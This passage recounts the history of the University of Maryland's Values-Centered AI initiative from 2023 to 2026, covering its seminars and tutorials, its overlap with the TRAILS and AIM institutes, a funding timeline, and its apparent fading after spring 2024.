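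Two years before VCAI's launch, Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel had also applied value sensitive design to AI and combined it with general principles, in *Mapping Value Sensitive Design onto AI for Social Good Principles* (2021).

VCAI's philosophers could supply something that the older method, value sensitive design, lacked. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in *What Values in Design?* (2011) that the method needs an ethical theory, because finding out what stakeholders value does not establish which values should prevail. Horty's work offers a precise way to record how people have resolved conflicts between values and to keep later decisions consistent with those resolutions. Because VCAI also included machine learning researchers, it could in principle have built that reasoning into a working system.

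Even this had a partial precedent in GenEth, an earlier system by Michael and Susan Anderson that Alcaraz and colleagues describe. Experts in a field named the ethically relevant features of a set of dilemmas and judged the right action in each, and the system derived general principles from their answers. The Andersons relied on experts, whereas VCAI wanted to involve communities. The new part may have been the plan to combine communities, formal ethics and machine learning in one program. The claim on the grant page is broader, and the page gives no example of a system built this way.

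## What the initiative did and what followed, 2023–2026

VCAI's founders had promised research, a curriculum and a resource for the whole campus. They clearly provided some of that resource through talks, tutorials and discussion groups in spring 2024, but there is much less evidence of the research or the curriculum. Meanwhile, Daumé took charge of two larger bodies: the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), which the university announced a month after VCAI, and the Artificial Intelligence Interdisciplinary Institute at Maryland (AIM), which opened in April 2024. VCAI's last known event took place that month.

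### Research and teaching

In the University of Maryland's launch story, the team said it would begin with education and transportation because it expected "tangible results" there. The university's grant page also lists healthcare, communication, accessibility, teamwork and "sensemaking" as starting points, which is a broad scope for a two-year project. In December 2023 the College of Education reported that the team was developing applications in five of these fields, but did not describe the applications. A College of Information article that month was still mostly about what VCAI hoped to do.

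Neither VCAI's home page nor the grant page lists any papers. Researchers normally credit their funders in their papers, so VCAI may have funded studies that are not listed on its website. The clearest known case of VCAI supporting research is Ilaria Canavotto's postdoctoral position.

Some VCAI members were working on these subjects with other funding. Jing Liu, the team's education researcher, shared in a $1.5 million National Science Foundation (NSF) grant to improve middle-grade mathematics teaching with AI, and later led a foundation-funded study of AI coaching tools for schools. The news listings on the University of Maryland's *Grand Challenges Grants* page include both, along with several reports from 2025 on self-driving scooters. But the page covers all 50 projects that won grants in 2023, and no headline connects this work with VCAI.

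Liu told the College of Education that VCAI brought together people "originally scattered across campus" who would probably not have talked otherwise. Those contacts may lead to research years later, but it would be hard to trace that research back to VCAI.

Daumé said at the launch that students wanted courses on ethics and AI, and that the main difficulty was bridging the gaps between disciplines. There is no known VCAI course or degree. The closest equivalent was a set of four tutorials in spring 2024, for faculty and postdoctoral researchers as well as students, on skills that people working on values-centered AI had "never had the time to dive into".

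### A meeting place for the campus

VCAI did more as a campus resource. On its University of Maryland home page, it invited anyone to join a mailing list and anyone with a university email address to join a Slack workspace for discussing AI. Starting February 1, 2024, it held Thursday afternoon seminars by Maryland faculty and outside speakers. It also ran roundtables with SODA, the university's Social Data Science Center. At each one, a faculty member chose an AI topic and other interested faculty signed up to discuss it.

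The tutorial closest to the founders' argument was an hour-long session on April 2 about working with communities, led by Vaishnav Kameswaran, a postdoctoral researcher at Maryland. According to the University of Maryland event listing, it would teach AI researchers the principles of community-based participatory work, in which the people concerned help shape a project. It would also cover what makes a partnership between researchers and a community succeed and why such research is hard to do fairly. The founders had not explained how communities would help interpret values, so this was a sensible skill to teach first. But an hour allows only an introduction, and no known document describes a partnership that came out of the session.

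On April 11 Maria Isabel Magaña Arango, a doctoral candidate in information studies, led a seminar on a dataset of participatory approaches to AI around the world. Participants could use the dataset and add to it, and the University of Maryland listing particularly emphasized perspectives from outside the global North. TRAILS had built the dataset, and VCAI co-sponsored the session as part of its own seminar series, so by then VCAI was partly providing an audience for the larger institute's research.

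### TRAILS

*UMD to Lead New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law* (Ventsias, 2023) announced TRAILS on May 4, 2023. NSF awarded it $20 million, part of it from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which VCAI also listed as a partner. Maryland leads the institute, whose other members are George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. According to HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a page compiled from federal spending data, the award runs five years, from June 2023 to May 2028. That averages $4 million a year, or 16 times the official limit for VCAI.

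The two bodies shared leaders. Daumé directs TRAILS, and the AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid* lists Katie Shilton as a co-principal investigator. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law* also names Shilton as the leader of TRAILS's work on participatory AI. Hernisa Kacorri, another VCAI member, joined the TRAILS team, according to the University of Maryland College of Information's version of the announcement.

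VCAI and TRAILS also had very similar missions. VCAI wanted to move AI from a "technology-centered approach" to a values-centered one. Ventsias wrote that TRAILS would change AI development from a practice driven mainly by technological innovation to one driven by ethics, human rights and the views of communities that developers had ignored.

The differences are mostly in method. TRAILS has four lines of research:

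- Communities take part in designing AI, so that systems reflect their values.
- Computer scientists develop algorithms that are more robust and easier to understand.
- Researchers measure how people perceive AI systems, using techniques from psychology.
- Specialists in governance study the rules for data and technology. Ethnographers also observe TRAILS itself and its partners, to see how technical choices affect governance.

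VCAI had planned to do the first two, but the third and fourth gave TRAILS a much stronger interest in measurement and law than VCAI had. The award summary does not mention the formal philosophy that John Horty and his colleagues brought to VCAI. TRAILS also started in different fields from VCAI: social media and other systems that spread information, and energy-intensive systems such as autonomous machines.

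Trust is also a slightly different goal from respect for values. In its press release on TRAILS, the university calls for people's trust in AI systems to match how trustworthy those systems are. A job applicant who rightly distrusts an employer's screening software already meets that standard, but the software may still treat the applicant unfairly. TRAILS's participatory work is meant to deal with that unfairness, and in that respect comes closest to what VCAI's founders wanted.

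### Did VCAI lead to TRAILS?

The small campus grant for VCAI could not have helped win the large federal grant for TRAILS, because of the deadlines, even though the university announced VCAI first. HigherGov's page identifies the competition that TRAILS won, and the National Science Foundation's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021) gives its schedule.

| Date | Body | Event |
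|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2021 | TRAILS | NSF opens the competition |
| January 14, 2022 | TRAILS | Preliminary proposals due |
| April 21, 2022 | VCAI | Maryland announces its Grand Challenges program |
| May 13, 2022 | TRAILS | Full proposals due |
| July 1, 2022 | VCAI | Letters of intent due |
| November 28–December 22, 2022 | TRAILS | NSF's scheduled interviews with shortlisted teams |
| February 16, 2023 | VCAI | Maryland announces the winners |
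| May 4, 2023 | TRAILS | Maryland announces the award |

NSF would review a full proposal only if the team had already submitted a matching preliminary one, so the TRAILS team must have outlined its plan by mid-January 2022, three months before Maryland's program existed. The full proposal was due seven weeks before VCAI's letter of intent. NSF also barred applicants from promising voluntary contributions, so the university could not have pledged VCAI's grant as part of the bid.

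VCAI and the federal bid grew in parallel from an overlapping group of researchers. If one influenced the other at the start, the federal bid probably shaped VCAI. In its 2021 call, NSF wrote that trustworthy AI must take into account "the ethical and social values of those affected", and that technologists would need to work with social scientists. Anyone who had spent months answering that call would have had plenty of material for a university proposal on values and AI. This is only an inference, because neither proposal is public, and Daumé and his colleagues had been writing about related ideas before the federal deadline.

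The order matters for judging the university's own figures. Maryland Today's *At 3-Year Anniversary, Grand Challenges Grants Program Reaps Major Returns* (2026) credits the program's 50 projects with bringing in $55 million in outside funding. The article doesn't break down the total by project, so it is unclear whether it includes any of TRAILS's $20 million. If it does, the total overstates what the campus grants achieved.

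### TRAILS from 2025 to 2026

TRAILS was still active in August 2026 and was making its fourth round of seed grants, small awards to help researchers start new projects. Ventsias (2026) reported that five teams would share just over $515,000.

One of these projects takes up a problem that VCAI's founders had raised. Shilton, Joseph Dunne of George Washington University, and Jwan Khisro, a postdoctoral researcher at Maryland, are studying what happens when local governments try to apply general AI principles in their daily work. Using cases from Maryland and Washington, D.C., they will examine what officials mean by trustworthy AI and how they involve the public in decisions. The study could show whether public officials do any better than the companies the founders criticized.

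TRAILS has changed how it describes its purpose. In 2023 it emphasized communities "whose voices have previously been marginalized". When it announced seven seed grants in July 2025, it instead wrote of encouraging "tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and human flourishing (TRAILS, 2025). The Trump administration was cutting research grants, and TRAILS may have adjusted its language to suit its funder, but there is no direct evidence of that. The institute still described its research as participatory.

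There is no sign that TRAILS lost federal money. By September 2025, NSF had committed about $17.2 million to it, or 86 percent of the promised total, with more than half of the award's five years left. In August 2026, Ventsias still described the award as $20 million. Maryland's public universities as a whole did lose funding, however. Conrad reported in *'Devastating': Maryland higher ed leaders say Trump cuts harm research, student aid* that their chancellor estimated the federal government had cut about $120 million of the $1 billion it provided for research.

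### AIM

Daumé told Federal News Network that AIM began in summer 2023, when the provost asked what an institute uniting AI research and teaching across campus would look like. A working group wrote a vision document that summer, and the deans of all 12 colleges and schools helped refine the plan. The university announced AIM on April 9, 2024, with Daumé as its first director. Sheena Erete, another member of the VCAI team, became associate director of research.

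Maryland Today's *UMD Launches Institute Focused on Ethical AI Development* lists the initiative, slightly misnamed the "Value-Centered AI Initiative", among the existing strengths on which AIM would build, along with TRAILS, the Center for Machine Learning and the Social Data Science Center. Such centers were to be "an instrumental part of AIM", but the article does not explain whether they would report to it or receive money from it.

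Maryland Today gave a different account in its 2026 anniversary article, writing that AIM "began as" an idea supported by the Grand Challenges program. The article does not name VCAI, but VCAI is the obvious candidate, since Daumé's team had asked that program for an AI institute in 2022. Daumé's account of how AIM started deserves more weight because he gave it around the time of the launch and had no reason to play down his own earlier project, whereas the university's article came two years later and celebrated the program's results. Both accounts could be partly right. The provost had helped run the competition in which Daumé's team proposed its institute, and she may well have had that proposal in mind when she asked for a bigger one.

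AIM also took over much of what VCAI had set out to do, on a far larger scale. VCAI had planned a curriculum, and AIM was to coordinate new majors and minors, graduate degrees, professional certificates and a course in AI literacy. Daumé said that first-year students in any major should have a range of AI courses to choose from. In November 2024 the University of Maryland announced plans to hire 40 faculty members to support AIM, as part of an investment of more than $100 million by the university and its partners (*Faculty expansion is one of the largest in university history*, 2024).

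### VCAI after spring 2024

VCAI had one known chance to extend its grant. On August 29, 2024, the university invited the six Impact Award teams to apply for a third and final year of funding, according to the University of Maryland Division of Research. The University of Maryland's *2024 RFP* (2024) let each team request up to $100,000 without matching money from its colleges. It required teams to explain what they had achieved and show how they would support themselves afterward. Teams also had to spend 90 percent of their first two years' funding before drawing on the third.

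The university was due to announce the winners on February 1, 2025, but no known document names them or shows whether VCAI applied. The University of Maryland news listings for the program, which run to June 2026, have no headline about the result.

Without the extension, VCAI's grant would have ended around the middle of 2025. The third year was to start on July 1, 2025, and Daumé's CV also dates the grant to 2023–2025. With the extension, it would have run until June 2026. Even teams granted extra time had to spend everything by the end of December 2026, so VCAI's original funding has run out or is about to.

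VCAI has probably been inactive for some time. In July 2026 its home page was still inviting people to the spring 2024 seminars and tutorials. The newest item on the College of Information's page about VCAI was from February 2024, when the university joined a national consortium on AI safety. By August 2026 Daumé was directing both TRAILS and AIM, which together covered most of VCAI's work and had far more money. Most likely, VCAI's members carried on under those two names and nobody formally closed the initiative. The group may still meet, or use a mailing list or Slack workspace that the public can't see.
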